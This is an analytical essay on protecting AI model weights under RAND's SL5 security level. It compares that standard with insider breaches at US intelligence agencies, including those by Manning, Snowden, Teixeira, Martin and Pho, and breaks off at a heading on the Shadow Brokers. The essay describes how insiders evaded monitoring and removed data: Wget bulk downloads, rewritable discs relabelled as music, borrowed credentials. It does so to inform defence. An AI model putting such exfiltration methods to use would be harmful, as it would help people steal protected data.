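# What breaches of intelligence agencies show about protecting AI model weights

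## The security standard for model weights and the comparison with spy agencies

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer's controls. As models have grown more capable, researchers and AI companies have begun to treat the weights as something a foreign state might try to steal, and to write security standards for that threat. The most demanding of these standards would require a company to withstand the most important operations of the most capable states.

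AI companies have little experience protecting secrets from the states that might try to steal model weights. Intelligence agencies have guarded secrets against the same states for decades, with vetted staff and guarded buildings, backed by criminal law, and have still lost some of their most important secrets. How those losses happened is directly relevant to what an AI company can hope to protect.

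### What a thief gains from the weights

The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights because they are the product of so much effort. RAND estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of years of graphics-processor time, and the training reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. The weights also depend on the training data and a long series of refinements in method. The result of all this work is stored in one set of files, which for the largest models of the time took up terabytes.

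Running the finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights and computers to run them on, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, estimated that stealing a model saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more when talent and infrastructure are included.

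The theft of a single copy of a model's weights amounts to a complete loss. The copy works as well as the original, which stays in place, so nothing looks missing. A developer who serves a model over the internet can monitor what customers ask of it and close the accounts of those who misuse it. The developer can do neither with a copy on someone else's machines, and cannot recall it. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. The weights are also only as secure as their worst-guarded copy, since a thief who finds a spare set on a neglected server can bypass the defenses around the main one.

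Stealing the weights gives a thief the whole current model, but not the team that will build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights from the techniques and know-how used to make them, and stolen weights reveal only some of that know-how.

### Five attackers and five levels of security

The protection that model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both scales unchanged in 2026.

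| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most of their efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but with access | SL3: likely stops them |
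| OC4: standard operations of leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

The steps are uneven. From OC4 to OC5, the workforce grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. The OC5 attacker also has advantages that money cannot quickly buy, such as expertise years ahead of anything public and access that a state has built up over decades. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Top-priority operations are much rarer. A leading state gives years, a very large budget and its best people to the handful it cares about most.

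RAND put insiders, meaning people with authorised access who take, leak or mishandle what they can reach, in OC3 with criminal gangs. It grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures differ in part. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a gang but already has access. A company therefore has to be able to stop an employee acting alone at SL3, two levels below the top. Someone whom a foreign service bribes or plants is better thought of as part of that service's operation, at OC4 or OC5.

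RAND describes each of the four lower security levels as a system that "can likely thwart" the attacker in question. Its wording for SL5 is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. "Most" implies that some of these operations will succeed even against a company that has taken every listed measure, and "plausibly be claimed" implies that nobody can demonstrate in advance that the others would fail. A single theft from an SL5 facility would therefore be consistent with the definition, though disastrous for the facility's owner.

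The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to hold off every attacker, and others said no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. In its press release for the report, RAND (2024) gave an amateur a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state a more than 80 percent chance. Those odds assume a victim with ordinary commercial security, roughly SL1, so they do not predict the risk to a company at SL5.

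RAND also listed minimum measures for each level. For SL5, these include an entirely isolated network for the weights (except while they are serving customers), supervision of everyone who enters the room, eight independent layers of security, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, its most closely held intelligence. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

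Designs have advanced since then. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an architecture for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run trained models, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. But Nevo found in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against operations of this kind. He doubted that anyone would build such a facility without government support.

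### How a government guards its secrets

Work with "Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information" has its own practices and vocabulary, beginning with the security clearance. A clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information. In the United States, applicants fill in a long form about their past, the SF-86, and investigators check the answers.

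A clearance means that the government trusts someone, but what that person may see depends on compartmentation, which divides secrets so that each person can reach only what their work requires. Where compartmentation works, a disloyal employee can give away only one compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend it to AI companies for the same reason. It is difficult to detect an operative whom a foreign state has placed on the staff, but strict compartments would confine that person to a single area of research.

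Intelligence agencies keep most of their secrets on classified networks, government networks for secret material that are separate from the internet. The separation is meant to prevent remote intrusion, which is entry to a system over a network by someone without authorised access. It makes intrusion much harder but not impossible, and RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes ways to reach networks that have no outside connection.

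Separation does much less to stop an insider, who already has access to a terminal and a valid password. The defence against insiders is user activity monitoring, which means recording and reviewing what each user does on a system so that somebody notices unusual copying. However the attacker gets in, the theft ends with exfiltration, the movement of data out of the system or the building without permission. Much of security design aims to make that step slow or conspicuous.

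### What the draft standard borrows

RAND said its lists were guidelines, not a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into a standard that engineers can build to. Its technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government security and data-centre operators. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first draft of the standard appeared in March 2026.

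*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's definition of an OC5 attacker, an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The operation also has a state's infrastructure and decades of accumulated access. The paper mainly considers attacks on a company close to automating AI research, whose models would help a rival state build better ones. The attack routes it lists include insiders, compromised suppliers, break-ins, network attacks and the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

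Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations, while RAND's definition covers only "most" of them. The omission may be unintentional, but taken literally it sets a stricter standard than RAND's, and RAND's wording is the fairer one to hold a company to.

The measures come largely from government. The task force starts with a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, and adds its own requirements. Later versions are to build on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, a baseline for cloud systems that hold secret data.

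Thiergart and colleagues draw their building requirements from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms in which staff may handle Sensitive Compartmented Information. All the hardware of the protected network, and every place from which staff can access it, must be in a "Red Zone" that follows the applicable parts of those rules. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with sound insulation and no windows except where safety codes require them. Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors that prevents one person from following another in.

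The draft adapts the government's ICD 705 rules largely by substituting terms. It replaces "classified information" with "SL5-protected information", a government clearance with the company's own highest vetting level, and the accrediting official with the company's chief security officer or site security manager.

The rules for staff follow the same pattern. Staff would fill in a "Private SF-86" and fall into five tiers, which Thiergart and colleagues present as the closest a private employer can feasibly get to government clearances. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and critical operations on the weights need two people's approval, so that one corrupt or coerced employee cannot act alone. Monitoring grows more intensive with each tier. The draft reprints NIST's explanation that Executive Order 13587 already requires every US organisation that handles classified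 information to run an insider threat programme, which includes monitoring what individual employees do on classified computers.

The network also resembles a classified one. It has no connection to outside networks, and traffic between the company's own sites must pass through two encryption devices from different makers, a practice that Thiergart and colleagues take from the National Security Agency (NSA). Within the network, the systems that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which are isolated even more strictly.

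The draft is stricter than the government rules it follows in a few places. It includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. It also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted, while the government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. The draft is weaker in other places. A company that certifies its own rooms has no outside inspector, and it can vet its staff only through sources that a private employer may lawfully consult. It also cannot count on getting the NSA's best encryption devices. Thiergart and colleagues list private vetting and self-certification as open questions.

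The agencies' record matters because SL5 copies its main measures from them. Nobody has yet run an AI company at SL5, so there is no direct evidence of how well the standard works, but the agencies have used the original versions of those measures for decades against the same states that the standard lists as attackers. RAND's own examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches begin with US intelligence agencies.

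Some people go much further and conclude from these breaches that AI companies cannot protect their model weights. They argue that intelligence agencies lost major secrets even though they had cleared staff, classified networks and legal powers that no company has.

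## Wide access to classified networks: Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

A secret gets harder to keep as more people can read it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo imagined the head of an AI company who lets 50 employees read the model weights and is 98 percent sure of each employee that he or she would not steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent (Nevo said 37), so a theft is more likely than not even though each employee seems trustworthy. In 2024, according to Nevo, even the AI companies that took security most seriously gave hundreds of people access to their weights. With 200 people at the same level of trust, the chance of no theft falls below 2 percent.

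Nevo himself called this estimate somewhat simplistic. Colleagues share working conditions, grievances and beliefs, so their choices about whether to leak may well be correlated. For the same average risk per person, that makes it more likely that nobody leaks, but also more likely that several people leak at once. In the extreme case, where all 50 would make the same choice, the chance of no leak is 98 percent, the same as for one person. That figure is also a guess about how people would respond to a bribe, a threat or an appeal to their ideals, not a measured rate.

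The calculation also assumes that everyone willing to leak succeeds. If monitoring stopped nine out of ten attempts, each person's risk would fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance that nothing leaks from a group of 50 would rise to about 90 percent. Fear of detection also reduces the number of people who try. If that alone halved each person's risk to 1 percent, the chance of no leak would be about 60 percent. But all 50 people could use the same gap in the monitoring, so the benefit depends on there being no easy way around it.

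### Why diplomatic cables were on a military network

US embassies report to Washington in cables, which include candid assessments of foreign governments. A soldier in Iraq could read them because of a push for wider sharing of information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that failures to share information across the government had crippled efforts to detect the plot. Congress responded with several laws to make agencies share, including one that Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins wrote in 2004. At a hearing in March 2011, Collins said that the "need to share" must replace the "need to know", the principle behind compartmentation (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012).

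The State Department set up a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy in 2006 and connected it to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret material, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Thomas Ferguson, a senior Defense Department intelligence official, said "we took a risk" by making information available so that military forces could reach into any database (Route Fifty, *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks*, 2011). *State database flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaks* (Federal News Network, 2011) reported that Net-Centric Diplomacy had inadvertently become a repository for a vast array of cables, including records of the government's most sensitive talks with foreign leaders. The database had no features to detect unauthorised downloading.

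Teresa Takai, the Defense Department's chief information officer, testified that about 220,000 computers had access to SIPRNet in 2011, according to a news report that Vulners carried. The number of people with access may have been quite different. But if there was one user per computer and 2 percent of them had leaked, there would have been 4,400 leakers, and nothing like that number has come to light. Cleared staff in ordinary conditions therefore seem far more reliable than the employees in Nevo's example, who have something worth hundreds of millions of dollars to sell.

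Even so, the size of the network makes a leak likely. If each of 220,000 people had a 99.999 percent chance of not leaking, the chance that none of them would leak would be only about 11 percent. No background investigation can establish that anyone is that reliable. On a network this large, security has to depend mainly on compartmentation and monitoring.

### What one analyst copied

Chelsea Manning, an Army private and intelligence analyst, deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq in October 2009. *United States v. Manning*, the appeal court's opinion published by FindLaw, shows that she had been through all the usual safeguards. She held a clearance that extended to compartmented information, had trained extensively in information security and had signed two nondisclosure agreements. In 2008 she had made a slide show that warned against posting classified information on the internet.

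Manning's job included downloading reports of military incidents and plotting them on maps. In the secure facility where she worked, she copied thousands of these reports from Iraq and Afghanistan onto a compact disc. She took the disc to her quarters and copied the files to her laptop and then to a memory card. In January 2010, while on leave in Maryland, she uploaded them to WikiLeaks, a website that published confidential government documents. Back in Iraq, she used the same method for a video of a helicopter attack and for 700 assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay.

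WikiLeaks was interested in a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, so Manning searched Net-Centric Diplomacy and found a cable about it from Reykjavik, the first she leaked. In late March she put Wget, a program that downloads files in bulk, on her work computer without permission. Wget bypassed the State Department's portal and fetched cables in the background while she did other work. Investigators found evidence that she had downloaded about 250,000 cables. She could not upload everything because one large file was corrupted. She pleaded guilty to sending more than 75 classified cables.

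SIPRNet's separation from the internet did not stop Manning, because she could carry a disc out of the building. In an online chat she described bringing in rewritable discs labelled as music, erasing the songs and writing compressed files in their place. By her account everyone in the office moved music and films on unmarked discs, and nobody suspected her.

No security system identified her either. WikiLeaks had published the Reykjavik cable early in the year and the helicopter video on 5 April. On 20 May, Manning began chatting with a hacker named Adrian Lamo and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on 25 May, about four months after her first upload, and the Army confined her within days. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison, which President Barack Obama commuted in January 2017 to time served plus 120 days.

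Much of this access was too wide by design. Manning, an analyst tracking attacks in Iraq, had no obvious need for a cable about a financial or diplomatic quarrel in Iceland, but her account could open it. Her appeal shows how little she had to break into. She argued that she had a right to access the cables and so could not have "exceeded authorized access" under the computer crime law. The U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld her conviction in *United States v. Manning* (2018), and its reasoning on this charge depended on her use of Wget. The judges wrote that "this would present a different issue" if she had clicked through the portal and downloaded the 75 cables one by one.

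### The case for sharing anyway

At the 2011 hearing, Lieberman and Collins feared that agencies would use WikiLeaks as a reason to go back to hoarding information instead of sharing it. Lieberman warned against "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". Collins credited sharing with helping to stop Najibullah Zazi's plot to bomb the New York subway. She also gave two examples of agencies failing to connect what they knew about an attacker: Nidal Hasan, accused of killing 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner that Christmas.

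These examples do not show how widely agencies should share information. Agencies tracking a suspected bomber need to pool what they know about him, but that does not require giving every analyst every embassy's reporting. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, said that not every person with a clearance needs every piece of information. His department had other ways to share. According to its written statement to the Senate, it automatically sent cables to more than 65 agencies based on requirements each agency had supplied.

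The State Department sent most of its cables through channels other than SIPRNet. Kennedy testified that it posted some 250,000 cables to SIPRNet while sending 2.4 million through other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks*. In late November 2010 the department removed the route with the widest access by cutting SIPRNet's connection to the cable database, but it kept sharing cables through the other channels.

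Collins wanted access to depend on a person's role, with a supervisor's approval for anything outside it. She also wanted better detection. She said her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost at once, while the military had failed to notice more than a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months. A law she and Lieberman had written in 2007 already required intelligence agencies to install some auditing tools, which could have included alerts for suspicious downloads. The Markle Foundation's task force on national security similarly argued for finer access controls and active audits rather than less sharing.

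AI companies have to make a similar trade-off. Nevo accepts that hundreds of developers and researchers in some sense need the weights for their jobs, but that doesn't have to mean letting each of them copy the files.

### The 2011 reform and Snowden's downloads

The Defense Department's first fixes included disabling disc writing and expanding monitoring. By March 2011, almost 90 percent of the computers with SIPRNet access could no longer write discs, but more than 22,000 still could. Takai and Ferguson told senators that simply knowing about the monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Manning's case gives some reason to doubt this. She apparently worried about being traced, since she had asked WikiLeaks' leader, Julian Assange, for help in using SIPRNet anonymously, but she went on copying.

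On 7 October 2011 Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (2011). According to a White House fact sheet, each agency that used classified networks had to name a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance. The order also created an Insider Threat Task Force under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. It called for agencies to share classified information with authorised users both immediately and securely, which were the two aims of the Senate debate.

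Nine months later, on 12 July 2012, Edward Snowden began downloading documents in bulk from National Security Agency networks. He was a systems administrator in Hawaii, working for Dell, an NSA contractor. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) gives the government's estimate that he removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. By August 2016, press outlets had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of those documents.

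The committee's report is openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or his co-workers, but its account of his methods draws on the NSA's technical reconstruction. None of these methods required advanced computer skills. He used Wget, the program Manning had used, which the NSA made available on its networks for administrators' legitimate work. Sometimes he wrote simple scripts to generate lists of pages for it to collect. He also used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials so that he could open files his own account could not. One of these colleagues later lost their clearance and resigned.

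Monitoring failed to catch Snowden partly because his job involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so his downloads triggered no alert for abnormal traffic. The NSA also logged what users did on ordinary desktop computers, but Snowden requested a desk setup that combined a physical computer with a virtual one running on a server, which gave him a loophole for removing the files. The published report redacts the exact steps. When he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in March 2013, his new desk lacked this setup, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours to take more files.

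Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May after telling his supervisor that he needed medical leave. Booz Allen started looking for him when he failed to return. It reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the first newspaper story appeared and nearly eleven months after the mass downloads began.

The House Intelligence Committee named three fairly simple measures that would have greatly reduced his haul or stopped him completely:

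- automatic detection of the malicious use of programs such as Wget;
- disabling removable media on the workstations of staff who had no need for it;
- requiring two people for any transfer of data to removable media.

The first two address weaknesses that Manning had exposed in 2010. Those weaknesses remained at the NSA in 2012 despite the executive order, and Congress later set a deadline of October 2014 for the intelligence agencies to fully implement the national insider-threat policy on their most sensitive networks. The NSA had still not finished its own list of reforms in August 2016.

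The draft SL5 standard already requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights, so an AI company that followed it would have a protection that the NSA lacked. Snowden's success is therefore weak evidence that such protections fail. It is much better evidence that a capable organisation can leave a known weakness open for years, and an AI company may do the same if fixing it slows down its researchers.

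### Warnings that did not lead to action

Some information that might have stopped Snowden was available before he took anything. Supervisors at the CIA, where he used to work, had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour, and in 2010 the CIA refused to restore his access to its information because of an entry in a shared clearance database. The NSA missed that entry when it first hired him as a contractor in 2009, because it checked the database about three weeks too early and the alert system did not work properly.

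A routine reinvestigation in 2011 was another chance to learn about Snowden's trouble at the CIA, but the investigators did not verify his employment there or talk to his supervisors. They found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. A later government review called their work incomplete. It is unclear whether the NSA would have turned him away if it had known everything the CIA knew, since workplace disputes are common and few people who have them steal documents.

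A more direct clue came in 2012, when another administrator noticed how much data Snowden was storing on his personal network drive and asked him about it. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The question was reasonable, but an independent check of the files would have been a better test than Snowden's own account.

The failure to act was more serious in the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard's 102nd Intelligence Wing. The Justice Department charged him in April 2023 over classified information shared on Discord, an online chat platform, in 2022 and 2023. His leaks came more than a decade after the executive order, when insider-threat programmes were no longer new.

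The Air Force Inspector General investigated the unit separately from the criminal case. The main findings, as summarised in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023), were that unit members' intentional failure to report security concerns and a poor culture around protecting classified information both contributed to the leaks. People in the unit withheld information they had, whereas the NSA's vetters in 2009 had never received the CIA's entry about Snowden.

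The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The Guard removed the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and took the intelligence group off its mission.

These failures need different remedies from excessive access. An organisation can reduce access by changing permissions, but getting people to report a colleague depends on whether they think it is their job and whether they expect their superiors to act. Nevo considers reporting by colleagues one of the more promising defences, because someone usually suspects an insider before the organisation finds out. The reporting system failed in Teixeira's unit because people who had concerns withheld them from the officials who could have investigated.

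## Years of unnoticed removal: Harold Martin and Nghia Pho

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all shared what they took, which gave the government a way to learn of the loss. Harold Martin and Nghia Pho took classified material home, but no one has shown that either deliberately gave it to anyone. With no leak to alert them, the agencies had to notice the removal itself. Pho removed material for about five years, and Martin for nearly 20.

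Clearances and compartments can keep a document from people who don't need it, but they don't affect what an authorised reader does with it afterwards. To notice when a copy leaves, an organisation needs records of who copied what, tight limits on who may use removable media such as memory sticks, guards who search people at the exit, and somebody to check that all of this works.

### Martin's two decades

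According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, Martin worked for at least seven private companies between December 1993 and August 2016, which assigned him to several government agencies as a contractor. He needed a clearance at each one, and at times he had access to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information. His clearance and duties gave him access to classified computer systems in secure buildings. From the late 1990s he took paper and digital documents home and kept them in his house in Glen Burnie, Maryland, and in his car. The documents carried classification markings, so a guard who found a paper one on him would have recognised it as classified at once.

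Agents searched Martin's house and car in August 2016. Prosecutors said the agents seized dozens of computers and other devices and found some 50 terabytes of information, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. That figure covers everything on the devices, and it is unclear how much was classified. Prosecutors also accused Martin of taking more than half a billion pages and said the hoard included the identities of covert intelligence officers, according to The Washington Times (2016). They made these claims while trying to persuade a judge to keep him in custody, and no jury tested them because he later pleaded guilty to a single count.

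The classified material in the hoard dated from 1996 to 2016, so Martin was still adding to it years after the 2011 executive order on insider threats, and after Snowden had shown the NSA how much a contractor could carry off. The Justice Department did not explain what led investigators to him when it announced the sentence. One theory was that his hoard had supplied the Shadow Brokers, a group that released purported NSA hacking tools that same August, but the court filings did not explicitly connect him to it.

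In his plea agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland (2019), Martin accepted nine years in prison for willful retention of national defense information, and Judge Richard Bennett imposed that sentence in July 2019. The offence is keeping the material, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he had passed it on. They had alleged that he talked online with people in Russian and other languages, but officials never found proof that he had shared anything, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). His lawyers described him as a hoarder and blamed mental illness. Bennett acknowledged there was no evidence that Martin had meant to pass the material on, but said that "people's lives were potentially in danger", DW reported.

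The government had repeated chances to stop Martin, because he had to keep his clearance valid through a series of assignments. But a clearance investigation mainly assesses whether a person seems trustworthy, and it is a poor way to find out whether he is keeping classified material in his car.

### Pho's home computer

Pho was an NSA employee who had worked since April 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*, he removed Top Secret and compartmented material from 2010 until March 2015 and kept it in several places around his house in Ellicott City, near Baltimore. The department described "massive troves" but gave no figure. Pho had signed numerous nondisclosure agreements and knew he was not allowed to take the material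 home. The Associated Press (2018) reported that he told the judge he had been trying to earn a promotion. Prosecutors asked for 96 months in prison, according to CyberScoop, and in September 2018 he received 66.

The NSA complained mainly that Pho had left a "tremendous volume" of sophisticated collection tools unprotected, some of it on devices connected to the internet. Admiral Michael Rogers, the agency's director, wrote this to the judge in a March 2018 letter submitted for the sentencing (National Security Agency, 2018). He argued that once the government loses control of classified material, it must often treat the material as compromised because it cannot be certain that it remains secret. The NSA had therefore abandoned "certain important initiatives" at great cost, although Rogers did not claim that a foreign service had copied the tools.

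It is less certain who else obtained the files. According to Fortune (2017), the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2017 that an NSA hacker had taken work home to a personal computer running antivirus software from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company. The Journal reported that the software had found and catalogued the files, and that Russian hackers then used what it had detected to single out the machine and steal a large amount of data. Kaspersky complained that the accusations rested on anonymous sources. SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSA Hacker Sentenced to Jail Over Kaspersky Leak* identified the hacker as Pho, but the Justice Department did not mention Kaspersky when it announced his sentence.

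Kaspersky Lab confirmed part of the story in its *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. Antivirus software compares the files on a computer with signatures, which are patterns typical of known malicious programs. It needs access to every file to do this, and it may send a copy of any that match to the company for analysis. In 2014 Kaspersky's analysts were writing signatures for the tools of the Equation Group, a hacking group that former NSA employees later described to Reuters as an NSA project.

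Between September and November 2014, these signatures matched 37 different files on a computer in the Baltimore area. One match was a compressed archive, and the software sent the whole archive to Kaspersky. It contained hacking tools, what looked like their source code, and four documents with classification markings. Kaspersky says that the analyst told the chief executive, who ordered staff to delete the archive, and that the company kept only the malicious programs.

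Kaspersky said it had found no sign of the files leaving its network, and suggested another way spies could have got them. On 4 October 2014 the computer's owner had installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which contained a backdoor (a hidden program that lets an outsider control the machine). He must have switched off the antivirus software to run it. The machine also set off 121 alerts unrelated to the Equation Group in two months.

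Kaspersky was investigating itself, and outsiders have only its word that the archive is gone. Its dates also differ slightly from those of the Journal, which had placed the incident in 2015. According to Fortune (2017), Kaspersky could not identify the owner and told Reuters only that it assumed this was the reported case, and the NSA declined to comment. But even if Kaspersky's account is accurate, files with classification markings went from a home computer to the servers of a foreign company whose network Israeli hackers had entered at some point. Whoever controlled the backdoor may have taken the files too. The NSA's monitoring of its own networks could not have detected either loss, because the files were on a computer the agency did not control.

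The Journal's sources said the government discovered the loss in spring 2016, about six years after Pho began taking material home. The Justice Department did not explain how it found him either.

### What the NSA had fixed by 2016

While Martin was still taking documents home, the NSA was running a programme called Secure the Net to stop insiders from removing data. The agency began it in June 2013 in response to Snowden's leaks, and it eventually included 40 measures. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

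Congress required the Department of Defense Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, to check. The auditors chose seven measures on high-risk access, mostly by administrators and other "privileged" users, who can do things on a system that ordinary users cannot. They visited four sites and reported on 29 August 2016, the same week Martin's thefts ended.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
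|---|---|
| Set up a new system of administration with tiers of access | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove privileges that they did not need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place; server racks unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partly in place; did not cover all high-risk users |
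| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective; did not cover all of them |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective; the number rose |

Data transfer agents are the people with permission to move data on or off a system with removable media. The NSA did not know how many it had before the programme began, because its manually kept list had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leaks. In January 2014 it made everyone who wanted this permission apply for it. It received fewer requests than its earlier estimate of the number of agents, which it could not support with records. It counted the difference as a reduction and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months.

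The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. In some cases, officials reported a measure as complete before writing their internal report on it.

The auditors found two of the seven measures effective, but they had picked the ones they thought carried the most risk, so that share isn't a fair estimate for all 40. Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, called the agency's progress a "good news story" and noted that no plan can completely remove the danger from insiders. The Inspector General agreed that some risk would always remain, but concluded that the NSA could have done more.

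The gap between the NSA's own count and the auditors' findings seems to me the most useful part of the audit for judging AI companies. The NSA had every reason to take these measures seriously, yet it reported some as complete that were not. Outside auditors had to try the server rack doors and ask for the lists to establish this. The draft SL5 standard would let a company certify its own secure rooms, so the company could make the same mistake.

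It also remained hard to stop people from removing paper and memory sticks. emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018) noted that a year after Pho was discovered, a translator named Reality Winner could still plug a memory stick into a Top Secret computer at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. In his response to a second audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), Rogers accepted that the agency had not established an adequate system of physical inspections.

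The second audit found that the NSA was doing fewer random inspections of one type. The agency replied that the total number of exit inspections had risen when other checks were counted. The auditors also recommended that the NSA identify every desktop computer on its network and work out how to monitor the ones where nobody was recording user activity. Monitoring can record that someone printed a document, but only a search is likely to find it in his bag.

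### Why a hoarder counts against a claim of top-level protection

SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nobody has shown that either man was working for such an operation, so strictly speaking neither case is an example of one succeeding. Both men also took material they could reach through their jobs, which is easier than stealing a specific item that an agency guards more closely than the rest.

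But the cases are evidence against a claim to SL5, because a spy could have used the same route. A search at the exit or an alarm for unusual copying has to work whatever the person's motive. If a foreign service had recruited Martin in the late 1990s, it could have received material for nearly two decades by the same method, and it would probably have taught him to hide the documents better than by leaving them in his car. A recruited spy does have to communicate with a handler, and often receives money, which gives investigators something to find. The NSA might therefore have caught a spy sooner than it caught a hoarder, but it would have had to detect something other than the removal of documents.

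Careless removal also makes theft much easier. A state may need its best people and a very large budget to get into a classified network, but nobody needs either to get into a home computer whose owner installs pirated software. The backdoor Kaspersky found was a commercial product that criminals could buy on Russian underground forums. An AI company could build an SL5 facility and still lose its model to an ordinary criminal if one engineer took a copy of the weights home to work on.

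The company would also have fewer ways to limit the damage. The NSA could abandon the tools that Pho had exposed and develop others, at great expense, but replacing a model would not stop anyone from using the stolen copy.

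## Stolen tools that work for the thief: the Shadow Brokers

The hacking tools on Pho's home computer differed from the diplomatic cables that Manning copied because anyone with a copy could use them to break into computers, including people who could never have written them. A stolen cable provides only information. The thief still has to act on it, and the people it concerns can change their plans once they learn of the loss.

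Stolen tools and stolen information overlap, since an expert who studies a stolen tool also learns how its makers work, and a stolen password is information that works much like a tool. But model weights clearly belong with the tools, because a thief can use them directly. The theft of hacking tools is therefore a better precedent for the theft of weights than the theft of documents is.

The most valuable hacking tools contain zero-day exploits, code that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Because the maker has had no chance to fix the flaw, the exploit works even on computers with every update installed.

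### From an auction to WannaCry

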